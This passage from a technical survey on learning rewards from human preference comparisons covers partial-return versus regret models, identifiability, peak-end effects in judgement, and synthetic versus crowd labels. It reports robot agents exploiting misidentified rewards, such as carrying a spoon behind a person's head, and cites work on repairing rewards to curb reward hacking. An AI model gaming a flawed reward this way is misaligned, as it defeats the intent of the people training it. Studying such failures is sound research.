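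RUDDER has no return to redistribute here. Ren and colleagues suggest that random subsets of steps might also work for learning from preferences, but leave this to future work.

Comparisons also have to link the clips to one another. A proof in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) implies that if the compared items fall into separate groups, with no comparisons between them, each group's scores can shift by its own constant. Step rewards help because two clips that were never compared may share steps. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of $p$ known features. In principle, comparisons that link $p+1$ suitably varied trajectories are then enough to determine the weights, provided that they record how strongly one trajectory is preferred. In practice,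 nobody knows whether the reward has that form or which trajectories to pick, so a dataset should be much larger.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited comparisons leave open when the discount factor is known. If judges make Bradley–Terry errors and compare every possible pair of fragments, including fragments of different lengths and even a single step against an empty fragment, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. The comparison with an empty fragment fixes the zero point.

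Comparisons of whole trajectories from the start leave more open. Suppose a second reward function pays the robot 3 extra points for entering cell 1 and takes them back when it leaves. Every complete trial has the same return as before, so no judge of complete trials could tell the two functions apart, but a clip that stops in cell 1 would reveal the difference. This kind of change, known as *potential shaping*, never alters which policies are optimal. (The bonus in the earlier example, which kept the robot shuttling back and forth, did so because the robot kept the points.)

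Skalse and colleagues find that judges who sometimes err reveal more about the reward than perfect judges do. A perfect judge's choices show which clip is better but not by how much. A Bradley–Terry judge errs more often when the clips are close in reward, so the error rate can be used to work out the difference between them. This works only if the errors have exactly the assumed form and there are enough repeated answers to measure their rate.

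### Three failures of summed rewards

A preference model is *identifiable* if unlimited data from it would determine which policies are optimal. Knox and colleagues proved that the partial-return model can fail to be identifiable in three situations, and that the regret model they propose instead is identifiable in all three.

**Trials of varying length.** Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect choices between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy when trials vary in length. If each step before the goal has a reward of −1, the agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible. Adding 2 makes each reward +1, so the agent should avoid the goal for as long as it can. Both reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, so fitting may produce either one. The judge's errors don't help distinguish them, because both functions give the same choice probabilities.

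Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. A judge who compares outcomes without error gives the same ranking in both cases, with winning above safety and safety above losing.

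A judge's errors distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9 in theory, but perhaps not in practice. A Bradley–Terry judge would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. No one collects that many answers about one pair, and misclicks would hide the difference anyway. If the judge were ten times less sensitive to each point, they would choose the win 75% of the time for a prize of 11 and 71% for a prize of 9, and a few thousand answers could distinguish those rates.

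The failure can occur even without chance. Suppose an agent can finish in one step that loses 10 points or take a two-step detour. The detour is the better route if each of its steps loses 4 points, but the worse one if each loses 6. In one-step clips, a perfect judge prefers the detour step to the 10-point step either way, so these comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Longer clips would distinguish them, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task for any fixed clip length.

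Choices between one-step clips contain no information about the agent's discount factor, because each clip contains only an immediate reward, which is not discounted. Yet the factor can change what the agent should do. An agent that can have 5 points now or 8 points two steps later should wait if its discount factor is 0.9 (the later reward is then worth 6.5) but not if it is 0.7 (3.9). Whoever trains the agent has to get the factor from somewhere else. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on language models used one-step clips.

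### Practical remedies

The simplest way to keep an added constant from changing the rankings is to make every trial equally long. If the robot's trials always last 20 steps, with the robot waiting after it reaches the treasure, an extra 2 points per step adds 40 points to every trajectory, so the rankings stay the same. The reward model then has to learn what the waiting steps are worth, so the judges need to see some of those steps.

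Fixed lengths also help prevent misleading test results. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, discusses two standard tests in which a car must reach a hilltop and a cart must keep a pole upright. The first ends when the agent succeeds, so any negative reward per step makes it hurry to the top. The second ends when the agent fails, so any positive reward per step makes it keep the pole up. An algorithm can solve either test by learning only the sign of the reward, in which case its score is little guide to how it would do on a real task. By default, the library blocks learning from preferences in environments where the length varies.

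Knox and colleagues tried a different fix. They set the reward after the end of a trial to 0 and included clips that run past the end. If each move has a reward of −1, a three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first move totals −1, and a clip of three wandering moves totals −3. If the reward is shifted to +1 per move, the totals become 1 and 3, and the predicted choice flips. Without such clips, the partial-return model did much worse with both simulated and human judges, and catastrophically worse on some tasks. The fix assumes that people place no value on the time after the end. Knox and colleagues doubt this is always true, since an agent that finishes early may be free to do something else useful.

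Other systems set the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues, for example, made the rewards average zero. In a task where every move has a reward of −1, that convention would make every reward 0, and the agent would gain no reward by reaching the goal sooner. Knox and colleagues ask researchers to state what such conventions assume. If the amount of noise in the judgements is also unknown, both the scale of the rewards and their zero point are uncertain. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two suitable extra labels on individual answers fix both, under a model with Gaussian noise.

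For gambles, a judge can compare sets of outcomes instead of single ones. If a gamble gains 9 with 52% probability and loses 10 otherwise, it loses on average but wins 52% of single comparisons against the safe action. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives a similar example, in which judges who see one trajectory from each policy tend to favour the worse policy, and analyses comparisons between batches of trajectories to avoid this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between probability distributions over trajectories determine the reward up to its scale and changes that don't affect the optimal policy. Whether people can compare batches reliably is a separate question.

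Longer clips also help, at least with simulated judges. Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 steps on 30 small tasks and found that longer clips generally led to better policies under the partial-return model, most clearly when the judge made no errors. Longer clips make it harder to assign credit to individual steps, but they cover more combinations of events.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

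Real datasets are finite, and they often resemble the clips that contain one step of each kind. Two features appear together so regularly that the answers hardly distinguish them. A reward model may then credit the wrong feature, and the agent will learn to produce that feature without the other.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known reward, fitted a reward model to them, and trained one agent on the fitted reward and another on the true one:

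| Task | Held-out choices predicted correctly | Success, fitted reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents hadn't failed to learn. On all three tasks, the fitted reward gave its own agent a higher score than the successful one.

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The true reward depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in these recordings, moving forward almost always brought the spoon closer. The fitted reward was higher for moving forward, so the robot carried the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with higher rewards in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Because it spun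 much faster than in any recording, this weak correlation gave it a large fitted reward.

Removing the irrelevant inputs helped a lot with reaching. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. Removing a relevant input was worse. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. An agent with the same restricted inputs, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

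Judges' errors also made the resulting policies much worse in Tien and colleagues' experiments, which used finite datasets, even though test accuracy stayed high. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which assumes unlimited answers, from which the error rates can be measured exactly. Some of Tien and colleagues' models reached 99.5% validation accuracy but produced worse policies than models trained on less data that reached 98.5%. High accuracy on held-out clips is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, because those clips share the correlations of the training clips.

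Tien and colleagues collected all these comparisons before training the agent. They recommend looking into collecting new ones during training, which worked for Ibarz and colleagues on Atari games. They also tried penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour, which requires no new comparisons, but performance got worse.

### Asking judges for reasons

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (March 2026) tried to learn more from each comparison by attaching a short reason to it, such as "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, still builds a clip's score from its individual steps. A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents clips, and the method splits each clip's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the part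 along the direction to explain the choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must also be about equal for the two clips, so that it can't explain the choice instead.

In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so within each task colour predicted the answer as well as size did. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table gives the share of picking comparisons that the reward models got right after the swap, with the stricter version of ReCouPLe in the last column:

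| Input and number of training tasks | One task, no reasons | All tasks, no reasons | All tasks, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions, 2 tasks | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Object positions, 4 tasks | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Camera images, 2 tasks | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Camera images, 4 tasks | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |

The plain model scored 16.7% from images, far below guessing, so it had mostly learned to pick by colour. Training on four tasks with different colour rules, still without reasons, raised that score to 53.3% by supplying some of the variation that a single task lacks. Adding reasons improved picking further in every row, but it didn't improve every task. With object positions and four tasks, the stricter version scored 86.0% on pulling, compared with 90.7% for the model without reasons.

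Judges may not need to explain every answer. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy on picking in the two-task test was still 78.3%. Using 16 different phrasings of the reason raised it to 86.7%, and doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised it to 91.3%. Hwang and colleagues also found that the reward model carried over only modestly to a task for which it had seen no comparisons, with 66.3% of choices correct against 54.7% without reasons.

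A program generated both the choices and the reasons, and all the tests were in simulation. The program had access to the feature that mattered, size, and always gave a relevant reason. People's reasons may be vague or incomplete, and collecting them takes time, so Hwang and colleagues suggest asking for a reason only when it is likely to resolve something the choice alone would not.

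## Testing whether people judge by summed reward

To test whether judges add up rewards, a researcher needs to know which step rewards they have in mind, and these are usually unknown. If judges prefer a clip of the robot walking towards the treasure, a reward model can make the sums fit that choice by giving points for every step in that direction, even if the judges weren't adding up rewards. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a game with known rewards and teaching those rewards to the judges.

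### The delivery game

The player drives a delivery van around a 10×10 grid, one cell at a time. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and both end the trip. Every other move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells also hold a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that subtracts 1. Coins stay in place when collected, but a coin at best offsets the points lost on the move, so the player can't gain points by circling one. From every cell, the best plan is to drive to the destination. The game was meant to let people spot bad driving easily without making the best route obvious.

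The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They saw the points displayed as dollars and learned that the aim was to make as much money as possible. They practised on small maps that each taught one or two rules, then played the real map twice. Each judge then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

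Of the 143 people who took part, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 for poor scores on a quiz about the rules. They excluded another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices. Excluding two thirds of the participants is drastic, but it doesn't obviously favour one theory over another, because a collision looks terrible whether a person adds up points or thinks about where the van is heading.

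### Choices between clips with a fixed difference in reward

Suppose clip A makes three moves on ordinary road, away from the destination, for a total of −3. Clip B crosses one brick cell towards the destination, for a total of −4. A judge who adds up points should tend to prefer A, and should prefer the clip with the higher total just as strongly in every other pair whose totals differ by 1, regardless of where the clips lead.

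Knox and colleagues therefore grouped pairs of clips by the difference between their partial returns. Within each group, they checked whether people's choices correlated with the change in state value from the start of a clip to its end. If people judge only by summed reward, the correlation should be about zero. It was at least 0.3 both when the partial returns differed by 1 point and when they differed by 2 (p < 0.0001). These were the only two groups with more than 30 answers and a useful spread of clips. A rank correlation of 0.3 is modest, but the partial returns can't explain it, because their difference is the same for every pair in a group.

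### Predicting held-out choices

The other test compared how well preference models predicted choices they had not been fitted to. One model used the partial return. Its main rival used regret, which in this game combines the partial return with the change in state value. Since the rewards were known, each model had only one number to fit, the scale that turns points into choice probabilities. Knox and colleagues also tried a more flexible model with separate weights for the value at the start, the partial return and the value at the end.

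| Preference model | Held-out loss | Typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Free weights | 0.55 | 58% |

The last column converts the average loss back into a probability (a geometric mean). None of the models predicts people well, partly because the data include "same" answers, on which no model can achieve a loss below 0.69. But regret's improvement over guessing is about two thirds larger than partial return's.

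The fitted weights of the freer model are more informative than its loss. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value at the end had a weight of 0.94 and the value at the start −0.53. Both would be zero if people judged only by summed reward, and they would be 1 and −1 if people judged only by regret. So people counted the van's final position almost as heavily as the points it collected on the way, but they only half corrected for how good its starting position was, and a van that started next to the destination got some credit for that.

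Christiano and colleagues assumed that a fixed fraction of people's answers are random. Adding this assumption didn't change any of the losses, so careless answers don't explain what the partial-return model missed.

### What one taught game can establish

These 50 people did not judge by the sum of the rewards they had learned, but this does not rule out that some other sum of step rewards fits their choices. Regret is itself a sum over steps, with each step's advantage in place of its reward. A reward model fitted to the choices of someone who judges by regret could therefore fit them very well, but its learned "rewards" would actually be advantages. The experiment can distinguish the two because the participants were taught the rewards beforehand.

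Several features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. Value generally rises as the van nears the destination, so people may have just liked to see it heading the right way, without estimating future return. Nothing in the game happens by chance, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would blame a good decision for an unlucky outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on the interface. They asked their judges to think about the van's overall profit, whereas Christiano and colleagues told theirs to consider only what happened in the clip. Knox and colleagues also deliberately picked many pairs on which the two models disagree. This made the test sharper, but the gap in loss would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs.

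Some evidence from outside the game also suggests that people don't judge only by summed reward. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and in which simple interventions could change those beliefs. Such beliefs should be irrelevant if people only add up the rewards shown in a clip, but they would matter if people consider what the agent will do after the clip ends.

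### How people sum up their own experiences

Psychologists tested the same assumption decades earlier, with pain instead of reward. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call summation over time an "appealingly simple model" of how people evaluate an episode. This model implies temporal monotonicity, the rule that adding a painful moment to an episode can only make it worse.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, gave people a direct choice that could violate the rule. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. They also did this with the other hand, but then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial came first half the time. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the two to repeat.

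Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the longer trial. In a repeat of the experiment without the dial that students had used to report their discomfort from moment to moment, 24 of 37 did. The preference came mainly from students who had felt the improvement. In the first experiment, 17 of the 21 students whose reported discomfort fell by at least 2 points on a 14-point scale chose the longer trial, while only 5 of the other 11 did. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge when choosing.

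Kahneman and colleagues explain this with two regularities. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an episode by something close to an average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. According to *duration neglect*, the episode's length hardly affects their judgment. The two trials had about the same worst moment, but the longer one had a better end.

Fitting the standard formula to these choices would assign a positive reward to the last 30 seconds, because the trials share their first 60 seconds and the longer trial must have the higher sum. An agent trained on that reward would keep its hand in the water as long as it could. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students wanted to do this. They think a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it.

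A later meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), confirmed the pattern across 174 effect sizes. The average of peak and end correlated with overall evaluations at 0.58, and duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments correlated with them about as strongly. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence that people don't add up moments over episodes of different lengths, but much weaker evidence that they ignore the moments other than the peak and end.

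*Summary assessment of experiences: The whole is different from the sum of its parts* (Ariely and Carmon, 2003) emphasizes the overall shape of an experience. A typical finding in this field is that people rate pain that climbs from 2 to 6 as worse than pain that stays at 4, and steady pain as worse than pain that falls from 6 to 2, although all three add up to 20 over five equal intervals.

### Unequal weights or no sum at all

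Some of these findings are stronger evidence against the standard assumption than others. The effect of a trend contradicts only the idea that every moment counts equally. A judge who adds up the moments but gives later ones more weight would also rate pain that rises as worse than pain that falls.

The cold-water result goes further, ruling out equal weights and any scheme in which a moment's weight stays the same when other moments follow it. But someone whose memory of earlier moments fades could still be summing rewards, because the extra 30 seconds would push the worst of the cold further into the past, where it counts for less.

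Averaging differs from summing in another way, because the weight of each moment depends on how many moments there are. If two clips have equal length, averaging divides both totals by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. Duration neglect therefore can't affect a system that compares only 25-step clips, but it becomes a problem when people compare whole trajectories of different lengths.

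The influence of the peak is the hardest to reconcile with adding. Suppose one clip has step penalties of 9, 0 and 1, and another has 4, 4 and 4. The totals are 10 and 12, so a judge who adds prefers the uneven clip. A peak-end judge averages the largest and last penalties, which gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 for the uneven clip and 4 for the steady one, and so prefers the steady clip. This judge also prefers the steady clip if the uneven clip's penalties come in the order 1, 9, 0 or 0, 1, 9. Extra weight on the first step could explain the first choice, but no fixed weights for the first, middle and last steps can produce all three. Across the three orders, each weight multiplies each of the uneven clip's penalties once, so that clip has the lower average weighted penalty and must be preferred in at least one comparison.

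Even this argument assumes that we know the scale of the rewards. If the judge feels a penalty of 9 as 81 and a penalty of 4 as 16, the totals become 82 and 48, and simple addition explains the judge's choices. A reward model fitted to those choices could learn this scale. Kim and colleagues' approach, in which the weights vary with the clip, could also account for the peak.

### Judging a clip is not remembering pain

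Unlike a student recalling how it felt to hold a hand in cold water, a person judging an agent watches a clip of only a second or two and doesn't have to recall a feeling. The judge also knows what the agent is supposed to achieve, and the end of an unfinished clip helps show whether it will succeed. People might give extra weight to endings in both settings. That is sensible in the delivery game, but it looks like a mistake in the cold-water experiment, where the last moment of the trial gave no information about what would follow.

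Some of the psychological evidence does come from people judging other people's discomfort. In an experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues, people read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. In another study, doctors and nurses rated patients' discomfort during colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Their ratings, too, depended on the worst and last moments, not the duration.

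But the way the series appears on the page matters a great deal, as Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, found when they repeated the task with lists of ratings. They gave some students the numbers and others a bar chart with room for 50 minutes of ratings. They then worked out which rule best described each student:

| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | Other |
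|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| Bar chart, fixed 50-minute axis | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Students who saw the list largely neglected duration, unlike those who saw the chart. In a second experiment, when the chart's axis stopped where each episode ended, much of the neglect returned and the share who added fell to 13%. Liersch and McKenzie conclude that people were estimating how much of the chart the bars filled. With the fixed axis, this is equivalent to adding.

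So people may not share a single rule that a preference model could learn. A progress bar or a replay button might change how judges combine the moments of a clip. Pooling all the judges' answers can also make a minority's rule look like everyone's. In the experiment, averaging and peak-end fitted the group's average ratings for the lists almost equally well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.84), although three times as many individuals used averaging as used peak-end.

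### Why benchmarks miss the problem

Few researchers who develop these methods would notice if people didn't judge by summed reward, because people supply few of the labels. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note that researchers often use synthetic feedback because user studies are costly and complex. A program can compute this feedback from a benchmark's true rewards. Like Christiano and colleagues' simulated judge, the program usually chooses the clip with the higher total reward.

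Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared such a program with a crowd. The agent was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Before the first round the agent had learned nothing about any of the tasks, so the crowd and the program could label the same clips for all three. A score of 1 in the table means that the agent did as well as one trained on the benchmark's own reward:

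| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels on which crowd and program agreed | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after first round, crowd labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Score after first round, program's labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average score after last round, crowd labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average score after last round, program's labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were more useful than the program's at the start, when the walker was mostly flailing. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the crowd often calling two bad clips equal, while the program always computed some tiny difference in reward and recorded it as a full preference. After the last of the ten rounds of labelling, the agents trained on the program's labels pulled ahead. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that synthetic labels are good enough for developing methods, but results from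 the end of training may not carry over to people.

The crowd may have been summing rewards and still disagreed with the program, because people may have been summing different rewards. For instance, the crowd's labels for "walk" produced a gait in which both feet left the ground, which is technically a run. The judges also disagreed with one another, especially in the first round, when their agreement was barely better than chance. This kind of comparison measures how much human labels differ from synthetic ones but can't show why.

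A benchmark that uses only the program's labels can't reveal the gap. The program labels pairs by summed reward alone, so a trajectory's ending affects the label only through the sum. Adding random mistakes to the labels doesn't help, because they are no more common in pairs with contrasting endings. A preference model that described people more accurately would probably score lower on such a benchmark than a summed-reward model, because it would account for an effect that is absent from the labels.

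### Testing your own judges

Anyone who already collects comparisons can run a version of Knox and colleagues' test. The easiest way to start is to use the current reward model to find pairs of clips with nearly equal predicted sums but very different endings, such as one that stops close to the goal and one that stops far from it. New judges then compare the clips in each pair. If people judge by summed reward and the model's predictions are right, they should choose the clip with the better ending about half the time. About 200 independent answers are enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split.

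The test's weak point is its assumption that the reward model's predictions are right. If the model undervalues something that tends to occur near the goal, judges who add perfectly will seem to favour good endings. The test can also miss a real preference for good endings. A model that has already learned to reward progress will give the two clips different sums, so the pairs that would reveal the preference are left out of the test. A small game whose rewards the judges are taught avoids both problems, but it is further from the real task.

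An even better test uses pairs of clips that differ only in how they end. In the delivery game, two clips could have identical costs, move by move, with one van finishing nearer the destination. If judges prefer that clip, they consider more than the sum, but they may be thinking ahead or just remembering the last thing they saw. Complete trips can separate these explanations. Two routes could have the same start, destination and total cost, with one crossing its brick cells early and the other late. Once the van has arrived, there is nothing left to predict, so judges who add up the costs and judges who think ahead should both be indifferent. A consistent preference for the route that crosses brick early would mean that judges give later moments more weight, as in the psychology experiments.

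The last step is to fit rival preference models to the same answers and compare their losses on held-out data. Sensible candidates are the plain sum, the sum plus the value of the final state, regret, and the average of the peak and the end. Each needs its own fitted scale and, if the rewards are unknown, its own fitted reward model. It is safest to hold out whole judges as well as pairs, so that no model achieves a lower loss by fitting one person's habits, and to compare the models separately for each judge who gave enough answers.

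Small differences in average loss can matter. The gap between partial return and regret in the delivery game was only 0.047 per answer, but over 1,812 answers it adds up to about 85 units of log-likelihood, far more than chance would produce if the answers were independent. In an ordinary dataset, the models all predict the same winner for most pairs, which shrinks the average gap. Researchers should therefore also report the loss separately for the pairs on which the models predict different winners. If the plain sum does as well as the other models on those pairs, the data from these judges give no reason to replace it.

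## Modelling choices by regret or expected return

If judges care where a segment leads, a researcher can keep the Markovian reward and change only the assumption about how judges use it. The predicted choice then also depends on how good the agent's decisions were, or on what is likely to happen next. Knox and colleagues proposed a version in which judges tend to prefer the segment with less *regret*.

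### Regret for a step and for a segment

The regret of a step is the expected return that the agent gives up by taking an action instead of the best one:

$$\text{regret}(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) = -A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where the star means that the agent acts optimally from then on. An optimal action has a regret of zero and any other action has a positive regret. A segment's regret is the sum over its steps, and the preference model is Bradley–Terry with regret in place of partial return and the sign reversed:

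$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big).$$

If nothing happens by chance, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, so the regret of a step is $V^*(s_t) - r_t - V^*(s_{t+1})$. Adding this up over a segment of $T$ steps cancels every intermediate value, because each one appears once at the end of a step and once at the start of the next. That leaves

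$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

For example, suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from the goal:

| Segment | Value at start | Partial return | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred. The regret model gives the first segment a chance of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%.

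Regret can also reverse a preference based on partial return. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. Partial return favours the first clip, since only the second car has lost any points, but regret favours the second, because its driver made better decisions.

If the robot heads straight for the treasure without the key, the regrets of its two moves add up to 8, the difference between the best possible return and the robot's return.

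### A lottery ticket that happens to win

When outcomes depend on chance, a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one well. *Change in expected return* is a measure that counts the luck:

$$\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big) - V^*(s_0).$$

This is the negative of the formula for regret in a deterministic environment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats it as a separate preference model because it differs from regret when outcomes involve chance. Luck doesn't affect regret, since $Q^*$ averages over everything that might follow an action.

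Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third score, the *bootstrapped return*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T).$$

Here $V$ has no star because it is the judge's estimate of future return, which may be wrong and need not assume optimal behaviour. The formula also does not subtract the value of the starting state.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 100. Buying it loses 0.9 points on average, so the best decision is not to buy, which is worth 0. In one of two clips, an agent buys a ticket and wins, but the clip ends before the prize arrives. In the other, the agent doesn't buy.

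| Score | Buys and wins | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | 0 |
| Regret, sign reversed | −0.9 | 0 |
| Change in expected return | 99 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge knows the ticket won | 99 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return, judge thinks it lost | −1 | 0 |

If the clip ran on until the prize arrived, the partial return would jump to 99, but the regret would still be 0.9.

The delivery game had no randomness, so its evidence for regret supports change in expected return equally well. Even without randomness, bootstrapped return differs from both when the clips start in different states, because it gives the value of the starting state a weight of 0 and the other two give it −1. The weight fitted to people's choices in that game was −0.53, about halfway between.

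### Comparing whole trajectories

Regret and partial return predict the same preference between two segments if both start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have deterministic transitions. The starting values then cancel, and the final states have zero value.

A researcher who shows judges whole trajectories therefore doesn't need to know which of the two models the judges follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use whole trajectories for this reason and accept that credit assignment becomes harder. In three of their four test tasks, trajectories lasted 100 to 300 steps, so each answer covered far more steps than in the 25-step Atari clips. They made an exception for the fourth task, a simulation of insulin treatment lasting 5,760 steps.

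Their method makes credit assignment easier by starting from a hand-written reward function and learning only a correction to it. If the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of trajectories correctly, training penalises any correction to the steps in that pair. If it ranks them wrongly, training favours lowering the rewards in the rejected trajectory over raising those in the preferred one. With simulated judges, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

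Even when judges compare whole trajectories, their preferences in tasks that involve chance depend on whether they judge by results or by decisions. Only a judge who goes by results will prefer a trajectory with a winning lottery ticket.

### Why regret is identifiable

Partial return can leave open which policies are optimal, even with unlimited data. Knox and colleagues prove that regret never does, provided that judges compare every possible pair of segments of some fixed length often enough. The proof takes four steps:

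1. The segment with less regret wins more than half the time, so the choices rank all segments by regret.
2. Regret can't fall below zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach zero. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. An action is optimal in a state if and only if it appears there in one of these segments.
4. A policy is optimal if and only if it uses only such actions, so any reward function that reproduces the choices has the same optimal policies as the true one.

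This argument holds however often judges make mistakes, even if they never make any. The gamble has equal odds of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If the prize is 11 points, a judge who goes by regret prefers the gamble to the safe action, even in a clip where the gamble loses. If the prize is 9, the same judge prefers the safe action, even to a gamble that wins. A judge who adds up rewards gives the same answers for both prizes.

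Under the regret model, adding a constant to every reward can also change the predicted choices. If the constant makes it worthwhile to avoid the goal, it changes which actions have zero regret. The discount factor affects regret in the same way, so the data can be used to correct a wrong guess about it.

The theorem covers the optimal policies for the task in which people made the comparisons. Two rewards with the same optimal policies in that task may have different ones if the task changes.

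### Fitting a reward through regret

The training loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but calculating the predicted choices is much harder with regret. Summing a candidate reward over a clip takes a few additions, while finding the clip's regret requires the optimal values under that reward, which means solving the task again each time training adjusts the reward.

Knox and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the type of road surface or whether there is a coin. They build a library of policies by generating random reward functions and solving the task for each one. For each policy, they calculate the expected total of each feature from each state onward. These totals, called *successor features*, don't depend on the reward weights.

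The value of a policy under any new reward is then its feature totals multiplied by the new weights. Suppose that, from some cell, one policy crosses four brick cells to reach the goal and another crosses six ordinary ones. If the reward is −2 for each brick cell and −1 for each ordinary cell, the policies' values are −8 and −6, and the estimate of the optimal value is the higher one, −6. If training changes the brick reward to −1.2, the values become −4.8 and −6, and the estimate becomes −4.8, without any new planning. (The algorithm actually uses a weighted average that gives the best policy the most weight, because a maximum is harder to optimise.) The best policy in the library can't have a higher value than the optimal one, so a poor library gives estimates that are too low.

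Knox and colleagues generated 100 variants of the delivery game to test how well each of the two preference models would do if judges followed it perfectly. They used each model to generate answers about three-move clips, then used the same model to learn from those answers. They counted a learned policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every dataset size, with and without errors in the answers, and the difference in scores was statistically significant (p < 0.05) in 86% of the comparisons.

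They then trained both models on parts of the human dataset from the delivery game. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, though the regret model almost always scored slightly higher. So in this small task, the better preference model mainly reduced the number of answers needed. The partial return model also had an advantage in this comparison, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than acting at random.

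### Judges who misunderstand the task

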